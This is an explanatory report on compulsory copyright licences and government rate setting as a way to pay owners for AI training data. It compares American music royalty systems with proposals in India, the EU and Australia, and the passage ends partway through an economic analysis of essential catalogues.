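# Government rate setting as a way to price AI training data

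## What a compulsory licence is and who sets its price

In copyright law, government rate setting means that a public body decides what someone must pay to copy or perform a work, whether or not the owner agrees. The United States has had a set price for recorded songs since 1909 and a public body to adjust such prices since the late 1970s. Governments in India, Europe and Australia are now considering similar schemes for artificial intelligence, which would let a company train a model on copyrighted works without permission in return for a royalty that a public body sets or supervises.

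Training an AI model raises a copyright question because it involves copying existing work. A language model is a very large set of numbers. Its developer, the company or institution that trains it, gathers text from books, newspapers and websites, cuts it into short pieces and has the model guess each piece from those before it. After every batch of guesses, software adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right answers more likely. Image and music models differ in the details but need the same huge collections of existing work. The developer has to download and store the works before training, and machines read them into memory repeatedly during training. Each of these steps makes copies, even if the finished model retains little of any one work. Copyright law reserves copying to the rightsholder, the person or company that owns the copyright.

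Developers reply that this copying needs no licence. In the United States they rely on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission. In 2023 the US Copyright Office asked the public whether Congress should consider a compulsory licence for training. *Copyright Office Seeks Comments on Compulsory Copyright License for Generative AI* (2024), a digest of the replies by the law firm Arnold & Porter, quotes a technology trade association's view that appeals courts have already accepted mass copying for computational analysis as fair use, and that training is one form of such analysis.

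Congress has responded to similar disputes with compulsory licences. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that the perforated paper rolls inside player pianos were not copies of the songs they played, and in 1968 and 1974 it held that cable systems did not infringe copyright when they relayed broadcast television. After the piano-roll ruling, and again after the cable rulings, Congress gave owners the right they had failed to win in court and, in the same law, let anyone use the works for a fee. Those owners lost no power to refuse, because the courts had ruled that they had none. A compulsory licence for AI training would bring owners money they could not otherwise claim if the copying is fair use, but it would take away their existing power to refuse if the copying is infringement.

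### One song through the American system

A compulsory licence is permission, granted by law rather than by the owner, to use works in return for a royalty. American lawyers also call it a statutory licence. The oldest one in the United States covers songs.

Suppose a band wants to record someone else's song and sell it on vinyl. The song, meaning the melody and words, has its own copyright, separate from the copyright in any recording of it. Section 115 of the Copyright Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, lets the band record the song once records of it have gone on sale in the United States with the copyright owner's authority. The songwriter can therefore choose who releases the song first, but not who records it afterwards. The band may adapt the arrangement to its own style but may not change the basic melody or the song's fundamental character.

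The band does not need the owner's permission, but it must send the owner a notice of intention before making the records or within thirty days of making them, and always before distributing any. If the Copyright Office's records do not show an owner and an address, the band files the notice with the Office instead. A band that does not give notice loses the compulsory licence, and its records infringe unless it has a private deal with the owner.

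The band then pays the owner a fixed rate. From 1 January 2027 this is 13.6 cents for each copy of the song, or 2.62 cents per minute of playing time if that comes to more, according to Newsroom America's *US Copyright Royalty Judges Announce 3.9% Cost-of-Living Increase* (2026). A thousand copies will cost the band $136 for a four-minute song and $183.40 for a seven-minute song. The rate doesn't depend on the price of the record or the fame of the song. The band must pay the owner directly by the twentieth of each month and include a statement of account, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Compulsory License for Making and Distributing Phonorecords Other Than Digital Phonorecord Deliveries* explains. If the band stops paying, the owner can give it thirty days' notice, after which the licence ends.

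An owner whom the Copyright Office's public records do not identify earns no royalties until they do, and can never collect for copies the band has already made and distributed. Music publishers have adapted to this rule, but a similar rule for AI training data would leave most people who write on the web unpaid, because they have never registered anything.

Streaming services license the same song differently, because a service with an enormous catalogue cannot sensibly send a notice for every song. In 2018 Congress replaced the song-by-song procedure for digital services with a blanket licence, which covers every work in a repertoire or class, however many the user takes. It became available in January 2021. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, designated a nonprofit, the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), to run it. According to The MLC's *How It Works*, services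 send in their royalties and a report of what listeners played each month, and the collective matches the plays to songs that owners have registered with it and pays those owners. By September 2026 it had paid out more than $4.2 billion. Some royalties are never matched to an owner, and in 2027 the collective will begin distributing unclaimed money by market share, according to The MLC's *July 2026 Member Newsletter* (2026).

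Nobody has to use the compulsory licence. A songwriter and a record company can agree on any price, and their contract generally replaces the set rate. But they negotiate knowing that the record company could pay the set rate without a deal.

### The rate and the division

Setting a price for copyrighted works can involve deciding both the rate, which determines how much users pay in total, and how to divide that total among the owners.

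With the vinyl record the two collapse into one. The band pays a fixed sum for each copy of a named song and sends it to that song's owner, so there is nothing left to divide. Peters (2002), in *CARP (Copyright Arbitration Royalty Panel) Structure and Process*, gives this as the reason why the 1909 law needed no agency at all: the statute itself fixed the price, and the user paid the owner directly. (Marybeth Peters was then Register of Copyrights.)

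When a user pays one sum for many works, setting the amount and dividing it among the owners are separate decisions. Cable systems, for example, pay their royalties to the Copyright Office, and owners of films, sports broadcasts and other programmes file competing claims for a share. A training royalty would very probably work this way too, since a developer would pay once for millions of works. But it would have no equivalent of the play counts used to divide streaming royalties.

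A royalty pool can be the right size even if it is divided wrongly, and vice versa. The two decisions are also made at different times. The Copyright Royalty Board, the three judges who set American royalties, sets rates in advance and divides the money years later, as its *Announcements* (2026) show. In January 2026 it opened cases to set several rates for 2028 to 2032, and five months earlier it had opened a case to divide cable and satellite royalties from 2022. Older pools are still in dispute. The federal appeals court in Washington threw out the Board's division of cable royalties for 2014 to 2017, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Says Copyright Board Must Explain Allocations*.

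### When a publisher refuses

Other arrangements for paying large numbers of owners can resemble a compulsory licence, but they differ in how they treat an owner who refuses, such as a book publisher that does not want its books in any training set at any price.

Under a compulsory licence, a publisher's refusal to license its books has no effect. A developer that follows the procedure and pays the royalty may use the books, and the publisher is entitled only to the royalty. Songwriters keep control over the first release of their songs, but a similar right would help publishers little, because they could exercise it only by not publishing.

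The publisher can stay out of a voluntary collective licence. Collecting societies license works and collect and distribute royalties for many rightsholders, with the owners' authorisation. ASCAP and BMI do this in the United States for public performances of songs, and the Copyright Clearance Center already sells voluntary licences for some AI uses in research and education. If the publisher does not sign up, the society cannot license its books, and a developer with the society's licence still has no permission to copy them.

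Extended collective licensing, which the Nordic countries developed in the 1960s, falls between these. A society negotiates a licence for its members, and the law extends it to owners who never joined, usually with a right to opt out. The publisher can still keep its books out, but it has to find out about the scheme and act, because the licence covers owners who do nothing.

A levy is a charge on a product or service that people use for copying, and it does not depend on which works they copy. Since 1992 American law has required makers and importers of digital audio recorders and blank recording media to pay into a fund for music owners. In exchange, owners cannot sue over the equipment or over home taping for private use. Under a levy, nobody asks the publisher for permission, so it cannot refuse and can only claim a share of the money.

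Arbitration after failed talks is harder to classify, because it depends on what counts as failure. The two sides negotiate, and if they cannot agree, a third party sets the terms. If the law lets a developer go to the arbitrator after the publisher has declined to talk, the publisher ends up with an imposed price, much as under a compulsory licence, but if both sides must consent to arbitration, the publisher can refuse.

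Real systems mix these. Every American rate case starts with three months of voluntary negotiation, and the judges may adopt a settlement between some of the parties as the rate for everyone. Anyone the rate would bind can comment, and participants in the case can object. A publisher that refuses to negotiate can therefore be bound by a price its competitors agreed to.

### From the Tribunal to the Board

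A rate setter is the tribunal, board, committee or court that fixes the royalty under a compulsory licence. The United States has tried three kinds. At first it had none, because Congress set the royalty at two cents a copy in the 1909 law and left it there for nearly seventy years. By the 1970s Congress thought a frozen price was unfair. It was also about to add licences for cable television, jukeboxes and noncommercial broadcasting, and someone would have to divide the cable and jukebox royalties.

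Peters recounts that the Senate first planned a three-member panel inside the Copyright Office, with the Register choosing the members for each dispute. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about election regulators, that only certain officials may appoint people who exercise executive power. Legislators feared that the panel would violate this rule, so they instead created an independent agency, the Copyright Royalty Tribunal, with five commissioners whom the President appointed. It began work around the start of 1978. Its cases came in bursts, with idle periods between them, and Congress cut the commissioners to three in 1990 and abolished the Tribunal in 1993.

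Congress then returned to a plan similar to the Senate's. For each case, the Librarian of Congress, whose library houses the Copyright Office, picked two arbitrators from a list, and those two chose a third. The panel had 180 days to recommend a rate or a division of royalties. The Librarian could reject the recommendation only if it was arbitrary or contrary to the Copyright Act.

These panels cost the parties a great deal, and no panel's decision bound the next, so a disappointed party had reason to try again with new arbitrators. Few of the arbitrators knew copyright law. Peters told a House subcommittee in 2002 that only three of the nine panel reports the Librarian had reviewed were acceptable. She was not a neutral witness, since her office advised the Librarian on those reviews and she wanted full-time staff to take over the panels' work. But losing parties had appealed six of the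 Librarian's decisions by then, and the court had upheld all six.

A 2004 statute replaced the panels with the Copyright Royalty Board. The Librarian appoints its three full-time judges to staggered six-year terms. All must be lawyers with at least seven years' experience. One must know copyright law well, another must know economics well, and the chief judge must have experience deciding cases. The current judges are Trevor Jefferson (chief), David Strickler and Steve Ruwe. The statute, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Proceedings by Copyright Royalty Judges*, gives them full independence in setting rates and dividing royalties, though they must follow the Register's answer to any new question of law. Parties can appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington.

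One weakness of a permanent board of three is that a change of judge can delay its decisions. When the chief judge changed during the last internet radio case, the Board had to hear closing arguments again in February 2026, on rates for a period that had begun on 1 January.

Most rates are reviewed every five years. If the parties do not settle, each files its full written case, including witness testimony, before seeing the other side's documents. Discovery, rebuttal and a hearing follow. The case over song royalties for 2028 to 2032 is now at the proposal stage, and Music Business Worldwide's *Here’s exactly what Amazon, Spotify, Apple and other streaming services want* (2026) reports that the main streaming services have filed their proposed rates. Between cases, the judges raise some rates with inflation. For example, the rate for a song on a record, which the Federal Register (2025)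 lists as 13.1 cents for 2026, rises to 13.6 cents in 2027.

Ruwe (2025), in *Past and Present Copyright Tribunals for Setting Royalties in the United States*, goes through the Board's licences one by one. Together with the statute, his account gives this list:

| Licence | Who relies on it | What the Board decides |
|---|---|---|
| Songs (section 115) | Record makers, download stores, streaming services | The rate, and the fee that digital services pay to run the MLC |
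| Sound recordings (sections 112 and 114) | Internet and satellite radio, some music subscription channels, suppliers of background music to businesses | The rate, and which body collects and pays out the money (so far SoundExchange) |
| Noncommercial broadcasting (section 118) | Public and educational stations that use published music and pictures | The rate |
| Cable (section 111) | Cable systems that relay broadcast television | Limited adjustments to the rate, and the division |
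| Satellite (section 119) | Satellite carriers that relay broadcast television | Adjustments to the rate, and the division |
| Digital audio recorders (chapter 10) | Makers and importers of recorders and blank media | Adjustments to the levy, and the division |

Jukeboxes no longer have a compulsory licence, because by 1990 copyright owners and jukebox operators had signed enough private agreements for Congress to remove it.

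Australia's Copyright Tribunal sets payments under the country's statutory licences and reviews the terms that collecting societies offer. In the United States, the collecting societies ASCAP and BMI operate under antitrust settlements, and federal judges in New York set the fee when either society cannot agree on one with a broadcaster, venue or streaming service.

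## The proposals for a set training royalty and the argument behind them

India, the European Union and Australia have not yet passed laws that set a royalty for AI training. An Indian government committee published a full scheme in December 2025. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, is consulting on copyright and AI, and Open Future, a European think tank on digital policy, has sent it a detailed design. Australia's government has circulated several options without choosing one. In the table, the royalty base is the quantity to which the rate applies, such as revenue or the number of plays.

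| Proposal | Can an owner refuse? | Who sets the rate? | Royalty base | Who collects? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India: government committee | No | A committee that the government appoints | Revenue from AI systems, once they earn any | One central body made up of collecting societies | Consultation over, no decision |
| EU: Open Future | Only by putting the work behind a paywall or other access control | Not yet named | Revenue in the EU from selling access to models | One EU fund | Discussion paper |
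| Australia: central fund | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | The fund | Government consulting |
| Australia: minimum number of deals | Only by digitally protecting the work | Developers and the owners who sign | Whatever they agree | The owners who sign | Government consulting |
| Australia: extended collective licensing | Only by digitally protecting the work | Developers and collecting societies, by negotiation | Whatever they agree | Collecting societies | Government consulting |

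### India

In April 2025 the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which oversees India's Copyright Office, formed a committee on generative AI and copyright. Technology companies wanted a free exception for text and data mining, or copying works so that software can find patterns in them. Creators wanted voluntary licensing. The committee rejected both, according to IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025), and proposed a mandatory blanket licence in a working paper of 8 December 2025.

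Under the proposal, as summarized in the law firm Fox Mandal's *AI Training* (2025), a developer could train on any work to which it had lawful access, and no owner could withhold a work. The developer could not break technical locks or bypass a paywall. But a paywall would probably not keep a book out of training, since a developer could get lawful access by buying the book like any other reader.

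The developer would file a form stating the categories, sources and nature of its data. It would owe nothing until its system earned money, then pay a percentage of the revenue every year. A government-appointed committee would set the percentage and review it every three years, and anyone unhappy with the rate could go to court. The obligation would apply retroactively to developers that trained their models before the law existed. If an owner sued, the developer would have to show that it had complied.

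One central body would collect the money. Its members would be collecting societies and similar organisations, one for each class of work. The body would split a developer's payment between the classes according to the shares of data reported on the developer's form. If the form listed 60 per cent of the data as text, the organisation for text would receive 60 per cent of the payment. Each organisation would then pay only the owners in its class who had registered their works online.

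Storyboard18's *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6* (2026) reports that the committee hoped to lower transaction costs, give developers legal certainty and give small developers the same access as large ones. The timing of the payment helps small developers because a start-up without customers would pay nothing, whereas a publisher negotiating privately might want a lump sum before the first sale.

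SFLC.in's *Comments on DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)*, from a digital-rights group, objects that creators could neither opt in to nor opt out of the compulsory licence. It adds that developers with such a licence could ignore the condition in some open licences that those who use freely shared work must share their own in turn. Obhan, in *India AI copyright paper*, asks why access to training data for privately owned models should count as a matter of major public interest. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* objects that registered copyright owners would share the money while openly governed projects such as Wikipedia, on which models also train, would get nothing. The legal scholar Scaria (2026) also expresses doubt in the title of his paper, *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright*.

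A July 2026 ruling gave developers less reason to accept the scheme. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the Delhi High Court refused the Indian news agency ANI an interim order against OpenAI over the use of its articles in training. The court's preliminary view, on ANI's facts, was that the training fell within India's fair dealing exception and did not infringe copyright. If that view survives a full trial, Indian copyright owners will be in roughly the same position as American songwriters after the piano-roll ruling of 1908, and a set royalty would make developers pay for something they could already do for free.

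The committee had gone quiet by October. It had promised a second paper by February, on the copyright status of AI output, but had not prepared it, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of film, music, publishing and news organisations that opposes such schemes, attributes the halt to resistance from the US government, the creative industries and technology companies.

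### The European Union

EU law already permits a good deal of AI training without payment. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, unless the owner has reserved the right, such as by putting a machine-readable notice on a website. Some owners dispute that the article covers generative AI. Under a set royalty, AI developers would have to pay for this copying, but owners would mostly lose the ability to opt out.

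Academics have discussed the idea for some time. Wolters Kluwer's *Remuneration for use of works in text and data mining* lists a proposal by the copyright scholars Christophe Geiger and Vincenzo Iaia to drop the exception for commercial mining and pay creators under a statutory right. Earlier in 2026 the French developer Mistral called for a European levy on content. But in a resolution of March 2026 the European Parliament rejected a global licence that would let developers train in exchange for a flat-rate payment.

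The Commission wants both better pay for creators and easier access to protected works for developers. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), published on 10 November as a contribution to the Commission's consultation, starts from the conflict between these goals. Making it easier for owners to reserve their rights reduces developers' access, while widening the copyright exceptions reduces owners' pay. Open Future proposes removing individual transactions between owners and developers.

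Under this proposal, a company would owe the royalty when it sold access in the EU to a model trained on publicly available content, whether it trained the model in Texas or Paris. The royalty would be a percentage of the company's EU revenue, so a company with €2 billion in worldwide revenue, €500 million of it from the EU, would pay it on the €500 million. The money would go into one EU fund. In return, copyright owners could no longer opt publicly available works out of training.

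Creators would hold a claim to payment that they could not sign away, and collecting societies would have to manage it for them. Most of the fund would go to creators and other rightsholders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A smaller fixed share would go to libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters, which meets Bot Populi's objection to India's plan. Research would be exempt, as would the release of a model under an open-source licence until somebody sold access to it.

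An owner could still refuse by keeping a work behind a paywall or another access control, and could then license it separately. This is a more useful way to refuse than India's, because buying a subscription would not give the developer a right to train. But an illustrator who finds clients by showing pictures online, or a local newspaper that depends on advertising, would have to choose between showing their work openly and being able to refuse.

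Open Future's announcement does not give a percentage or specify who would set the rate, and the think tank leaves the size of each share and the exact treatment of open models for later discussion. It consulted two European developers, Mistral and the AI image company Black Forest Labs, while designing the proposal. Both would gain legal certainty from it, though Open Future says the proposal is its own.

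### Australia

Australia's government, by contrast, ruled out an exception for text and data mining in October 2025, and a government reference group began to study paid collective licensing, according to Mallesons' *Creators first*, a law firm's note. In July 2026, developers offered annual payments into a fund for creative workers in return for permission to train, according to So (2026), in *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse*. The Australian organisation Good Ancestors has proposed a similar scheme that combines a training permit with a fund. Its chief executive defends the scheme in The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* as a way past the stalled talks between developers and copyright owners.

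The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, replied that month that no company should build AI from Australian works without the artist's control, including control over the price. Taken literally, this rules out any set royalty, because a rate setter decides the price when the owner does not.

Two months later an independent senator, David Pocock, tabled screenshots of a confidential government consultation document called "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two options in it. The first would let a developer that had signed deals with enough rights companies train on all Australian material that its owners had not digitally protected. Under the second, developers would sign deals with collecting societies and other industry bodies, and those deals would also cover non-members in the same industry. The second option is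 effectively extended collective licensing, which owners could opt out of by digitally protecting their work. The opposition's legal spokesperson, Michaelia Cash, called the plan "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on".

By November the press was describing the options slightly differently. Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) lists a central fund to which developers would contribute and the minimum number of deals. The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026) quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which understood the government to be considering something "close to a form of statutory authorisation with conditions attached". The article argues against the idea.

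Unlike a set royalty, a minimum number of deals would fix how many agreements a developer needed and leave the price of each to the parties. A developer would look for the cheapest agreements that counted towards the total. Owners would have reason to undercut one another, because a developer that had reached the minimum could train on everyone else's works without a deal. Rules on which deals counted, and how large they had to be, would have much of the effect of setting a price.

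The scheme's aim of attracting investment also limits what it could charge. The government hopes for a reported $150 billion of data centre investment over the next decade, and developers say they will not train in Australia under the present law. But they can train elsewhere on the same Australian books and songs and sell the model to Australians. A royalty that applied only to training inside the country therefore couldn't be much higher than what a developer would save by training there instead of abroad. Rod Sims, a former chair of Australia's competition regulator who led the design of a code that made Google and Meta pay media companies, says the plans could turn Australia into a "tax haven" for AI companies. Open Future's proposal would avoid this problem by charging on sales in the EU, wherever the training took place.

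On 24 November a parliamentary committee recommended that the government make it easier and fairer for creators to be paid by companies that train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that break the rules, but it did not say how. Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators’ work*, notes that the law firm Shine had opened an investigation into a possible class action against the main developers four days earlier. Bansal finds the two moves hard to reconcile, because a payment scheme would allow training once someone pays, while the claimants in the lawsuit would argue that training needed consent. The government expects to have draft legislation in early 2027.

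### The American preference for waiting

The US Copyright Office's 2025 report on AI training found that a market for training licences was developing and recommended letting it continue without government intervention. If the market failed for particular kinds of work, the Office thought Congress should consider a narrow remedy, such as extended collective licensing. According to the Digital Creators Coalition, Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, cited the report in February 2026 to oppose the Indian government's plan, arguing that India had not studied its market and risked displacing arrangements that were working. The Productivity Commission, the Australian government's economic adviser, has likewise recommended a three-year wait before any special copyright exemption for AI.

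The Office and the Indian committee disagree more about whether voluntary licensing can work than about principle. Both would accept some intervention if it could not.

### The argument for compulsion

The case for a set royalty rests on three premises:

- Developers need works from more owners than they can contract with.
- Voluntary deals leave out small owners.
- A public body can find a price near enough to the right one.

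If all three hold, a compulsory licence would produce training that the market would prevent and payments that the market would never make.

One argument for a set royalty is that training data has too many owners for developers to negotiate with each one. If a blogger's writing is worth $5 to a developer, but finding the blogger, agreeing terms and arranging payment costs $50, the developer will not make the deal, even though both would be happy with it if contracts cost nothing. With a million such bloggers, the developer would spend $50 million to license $5 million worth of text. Economists call this a market failure due to transaction costs, and it can happen even when neither side is greedy or obstinate. The Delhi High Court accepted a version of the argument when it said that needing licences from multiple sources would make language models economically unviable, and OpenAI and Anthropic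 told the Australian government that individual agreements were impractical.

Sims does not believe the AI companies. He points out that Australia's big supermarkets, Spotify and Netflix all deal regularly with far more suppliers than the AI companies seem willing to. The supermarkets are a weak comparison, since farmers who want to sell to them come forward with a name and a bank account, unlike anonymous authors of forum posts. Spotify is a better comparison, but it also counts against his argument, because in the United States the company gets the right to reproduce songs largely through the compulsory blanket licence of 2018.

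Sims's argument is stronger for the large owners. A few dozen contracts with news groups, book publishers, record companies and picture agencies would cover a great many works, and a developer can sign them however many bloggers there are. Voluntary licensing has grown quickly among these owners, and the main developers now have agreements with large publishers and music companies. The News/Media Alliance (2026), in a letter to Albanese that dozens of rightsholder groups signed, warns that a statutory pool would destroy these markets. The groups have an interest in making this claim, and one of them, the Copyright Clearance Center, sells AI licences itself. The existence of the deals, however, can be confirmed without relying on the letter.

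The Australian evidence against voluntary licensing is weaker than it looks. APRA AMCOS, the country's music collecting society, says no major AI platform has asked it for a licence in four years, and Good Ancestors' chief executive says owners and developers are not on track to agree. But a developer that can train abroad has little reason to buy an Australian licence at any price, so the lack of requests shows very little about whether contracting is too expensive. APRA AMCOS says it is willing to negotiate a price, and one contract with it would cover a very large number of songs.

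The premise also assumes that developers need the works they cannot license one by one. A developer can train a model on works that are out of copyright, works under open licences and works it has paid for. The model will probably be worse in some respects, but nobody has to give the developer the same access to text as its competitors. Developers can show that they want the other works, but not that they need them. Obhan asked the Indian committee whether the public should help developers get them, and the transaction-cost argument does not settle that question.

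Open Future's main objection to the licensing market is that it connects the largest developers with the largest owners and leaves out nearly everyone else on both sides. Even rapid growth in the number of deals would still leave out most people who have ever posted a story or a photograph, because a contract with any one of them would cost more than it was worth. The proponents are right about this, and waiting, as the Copyright Office advises, will not change much for these people.

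A market with only private deals also hurts small developers. Rich companies can pay for exclusive or expensive agreements and new ones cannot, which may entrench the companies that are already ahead. A royalty charged as a percentage of revenue would at least give small developers the same terms as large ones.

Whether a set royalty would reach small owners is much less certain. India's scheme would pay only people who register, and under the American song licence, owners who did not know about such a condition have gone unpaid. The sums may also be too small to be worth claiming. If a fund took in $1 billion a year and 100 million people had equal claims on it, each would get $10 before administrative costs. The News/Media Alliance says any such pool would be overstretched and underfunded. In that case, the compulsory licence would guarantee AI developers the use of small owners' works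 but add little to those owners' incomes, and larger owners, who have the means to register everything, would collect most of the money.

Still, small owners would give up less than large ones. A novelist with one book has little bargaining power, since no model depends on that book, so the right to refuse matters to the novelist mainly as a principle. A large publisher can threaten to refuse in order to get a better price, which it could no longer do under a compulsory licence. This helps explain why so many organisations of publishers and record companies signed the letters to Albanese, although groups of authors, illustrators and songwriters signed too.

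Even if the premises about numbers and small owners are true, they support only some kind of collective licence. Extended collective licensing is one kind, and it lets owners leave. Supporters of India's scheme need another reason to deny owners that choice.

One possible reason is that opt-outs do not work. Owners can remove works from websites they control but not from copies that other people have posted elsewhere, and small owners may not know that they need to reserve their rights. The News/Media Alliance, which opposes compulsory licensing, calls registries burdensome and technical notices on websites unworkable, and it says that experience in the EU shows that opt-outs fail in practice. It concludes that developers should ask permission first. Someone who thinks asking first is impossible could use the same evidence to argue for paying all owners without letting them refuse.

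Another possible reason for a compulsory licence is to prevent holdout. If a few catalogues were essential to a good model, their owners could each demand a very high price. But developers have trained capable models without any one publisher's agreement, and most works have close substitutes. Holdout therefore looks like a smaller danger for developers licensing text than for music services that must offer every major record company's songs.

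The last premise requires only that a mistaken rate do less harm than the deals that never happen, so a rate setter does not have to find the exact price a free market would have reached. If the rate is too low, owners subsidise developers, and if it is too high, some developers train on less or leave. A blogger with no prospect of a contract would gain from almost any positive rate, but a newspaper group with a signed licence would lose from a public rate below its contract price, because a developer will not renew at the higher price. A scheme that covered both at one rate would need to get the price right for the newspaper group, which has the most money at stake. Open Future's exemption for paywalled content reduces the problem, since the owners most likely to have private deals could stay out.

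The record of the Copyright Royalty Board is the best evidence on whether a public body can do this.

### Treaty objections

The rightsholders argue in their letters that Australia could not lawfully adopt any of its options. Most of their argument rests on the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which dates from 1886 and binds nearly every country. Later agreements, including the World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement and the WIPO Copyright Treaty, build on it. The convention gives authors the exclusive right to authorise copying. A country may make an exception only if it passes the three-step test, which requires that the exception apply only in certain special cases, not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, and not unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests.

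The objectors say that a licence to copy everything on the open web is the opposite of a special case, and that selling training licences has become a normal way of exploiting a work. In IMPF's *International and Australian Rightsholder Letter to Prime Minister* (2026), music publishers and other rightsholders attack the permit and fund and make the same complaint about treaty obligations.

The treaty expressly lets countries impose compulsory licences for recording songs and for broadcasting, as long as the author receives fair payment, which is why the American song licence is lawful. It has no such clause for books or newspapers, so a government would have to rely on the three-step test, where payment can help. The diplomats who drafted the test in 1967 wrote in their report that a business making a fairly large number of photocopies for its own use might not unreasonably harm authors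 if the law gave them equitable payment. But they treated payment as relevant only to the question of unreasonable harm, which is the last step, so a use that conflicts with normal exploitation of the work fails the test however much the user pays.

Much therefore depends on whether owners normally sell training licences, the same question that divides the Copyright Office and the Indian committee. The objection is strong for a newspaper group with several such deals but weak for a blogger who could never make one, because a royalty would not replace any sale the blogger would have made. A scheme would be safest under the treaty if it covered only works that the licensing market does not reach. Extended collective licensing and Open Future's exemption for paywalled works both go some way towards this, but India's universal licence does not.

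The Digital Creators Coalition says a fund for Australian creators alone would break the trade agreement between Australia and the United States, which requires each country to treat the other's copyright owners as well as it treats its own. Paying foreign owners too would solve the legal problem but create a political one, because a large part of any training set comes from abroad, so a large part of the fund would leave the country.

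The Berne Convention also forbids countries to make the exercise of copyright depend on a formality, which could conflict with schemes that pay only registered owners or protect only digitally locked works. Governments would answer that registration is a practical condition for receiving money and leaves the copyright itself intact. The United States already requires registration for payment under its own song licence. This answer is less convincing when owners must install a digital lock to keep the power to refuse use of their work.

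A government that breaks these rules might face milder consequences than the letters imply. In 2000 a World Trade Organization panel found that the United States had violated the three-step test by letting most of its bars and restaurants play broadcast music without paying, but Congress never changed the law. A smaller country that depends on access to the American market could face harsher treatment, and the Indian committee has already met opposition from Washington.

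### The Australian constitution

Sims has raised a separate objection based on the Australian constitution, which allows the federal parliament to acquire property only "on just terms". Copyright is property, and Sims thinks overseas owners could go to court to challenge a scheme that forced them to accept a set payment.

The government could point out that Australian law already contains statutory licences, including those for schools and government departments, and that the Copyright Tribunal settles the payment. The High Court has also been reluctant to find an acquisition of property in copyright cases, and in 2012 it upheld a legal cap on what radio stations pay to broadcast recordings. Its reasoning is of limited help to the government, though, because the 1968 Act had made the copyright in those recordings subject to the broadcasting licence from the start. The owners had therefore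 never held the fuller right they said they had lost, whereas a training licence would reduce copyrights that people already own.

An older case is closer in some ways. In 1989 Parliament allowed people to tape music at home and put a levy on blank tapes to pay the owners. Tape manufacturers challenged the levy, and in 1993 a majority of the High Court held that the loss of the owners' right to prevent home taping was not an acquisition, because nobody had gained property from it. A court could distinguish the case, because an AI developer would gain something more substantial from a training licence than people gained from taping music at home. But the majority struck down the levy because it was a tax and Parliament had not passed it in a separate law, as the constitution requires for taxes. Compulsory contributions from AI companies to a central fund would raise the same question, and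 the government could probably resolve it by putting the charge in its own Act.

If a court did find an acquisition, the scheme could survive as long as the terms were just. Owners would then argue that the set royalty was too low to be just, and judges would have to decide what a fair price for training would have been.

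## The hypothetical market: what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller

When the Copyright Royalty Board sets the price of playing recordings on internet radio, section 114(f) of the Copyright Act requires it to choose the rates that "most clearly represent" those that would have been "negotiated in the marketplace between a willing buyer and a ...". Congress extended this willing buyer/willing seller standard to songs in 2018.

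The judges cannot look this price up, because the compulsory licence removed the market that would have produced it. A webcaster (an internet radio service) can play every recording at the set rate, so it has no reason to pay more, and a record company cannot refuse to supply it. Any deal the two sign will reflect the set rate. The judges have to imagine a market without the compulsory licence, which they call the hypothetical market, and work out the price it would have produced.

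In its first internet radio decision, in 2007, the Board defined the hypothetical market. The buyers were webcasters who could not rely on a compulsory licence, the sellers were record companies free to refuse, and the product was a blanket licence for all of a company's recordings. The Board accepted that buyers and sellers varied a great deal and looked for a rate to which most of them would agree. Robertson (2008), in *Sparing Internet Radio from the Real Threat of the Hypothetical Marketplace*, objected that a single market grouped hobbyists who relied on donations with companies that had billions in revenue. He wanted the Board to imagine a separate market for each kind of webcaster, and reported that the new rates would take 70 per cent of the income of Pandora, then a promising start-up.

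Later events partly supported his view. Under a settlement that Congress made possible in 2009, services that only webcast paid 0.13 cents a play in 2014, a little over half the statutory rate of 0.23 cents. The Board itself set different rates for free and subscription services in its decision for 2016 to 2020, known as Web IV.

### Catalogues that a buyer cannot do without

Without the compulsory licence, a music service would still have to buy from the record companies. Universal, Sony and Warner own most of the recordings that people want to hear, and a service that lacked any one of their catalogues would struggle to keep its listeners. Economists call such sellers a complementary oligopoly, meaning a few sellers, all of whose products the buyer needs. They do not compete on price, because a service that buys from one still has to buy from the others.

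Suppose that streaming services sell 12 − P million subscriptions when the licences for all the music cost P dollars a month per subscriber, and that supplying the music costs the owners nothing. If one company owns all the music, it earns P × (12 − P) million dollars a month. It earns the most by charging $6, which leads to 6 million subscriptions and $36 million a month.

If the music is instead split between two companies, both of them essential, and each charges $3, the total is still $6 and each earns $18 million. But if one raises its price to $4, subscriptions fall to 5 million and it earns $20 million, while the other company's income drops to $15 million. The company that raised its price gets all of the increase and bears only part of the loss in sales. The other company has the same incentive, and only when both charge $4 can neither gain by changing its price again. The total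 price is then $8, and the two companies together earn $32 million, less than the single owner did.

With n essential owners, each charges 12/(n + 1) dollars and the total is 12n/(n + 1).

| Essential owners | Each charges | Total price | Subscriptions (millions) | Owners' combined income ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.00 | $6.00 | 6.0 | 36 |
| 2 | $4.00 | $8.00 | 4.0 | 32 |
| 3 | $3.00 | $9.00 | 3.0 | 27 |
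| 4 | $2.40 | $9.60 | 2.4 | 23 |
| 11 | $1.00 | $11.00 | 1.0 | 11 |

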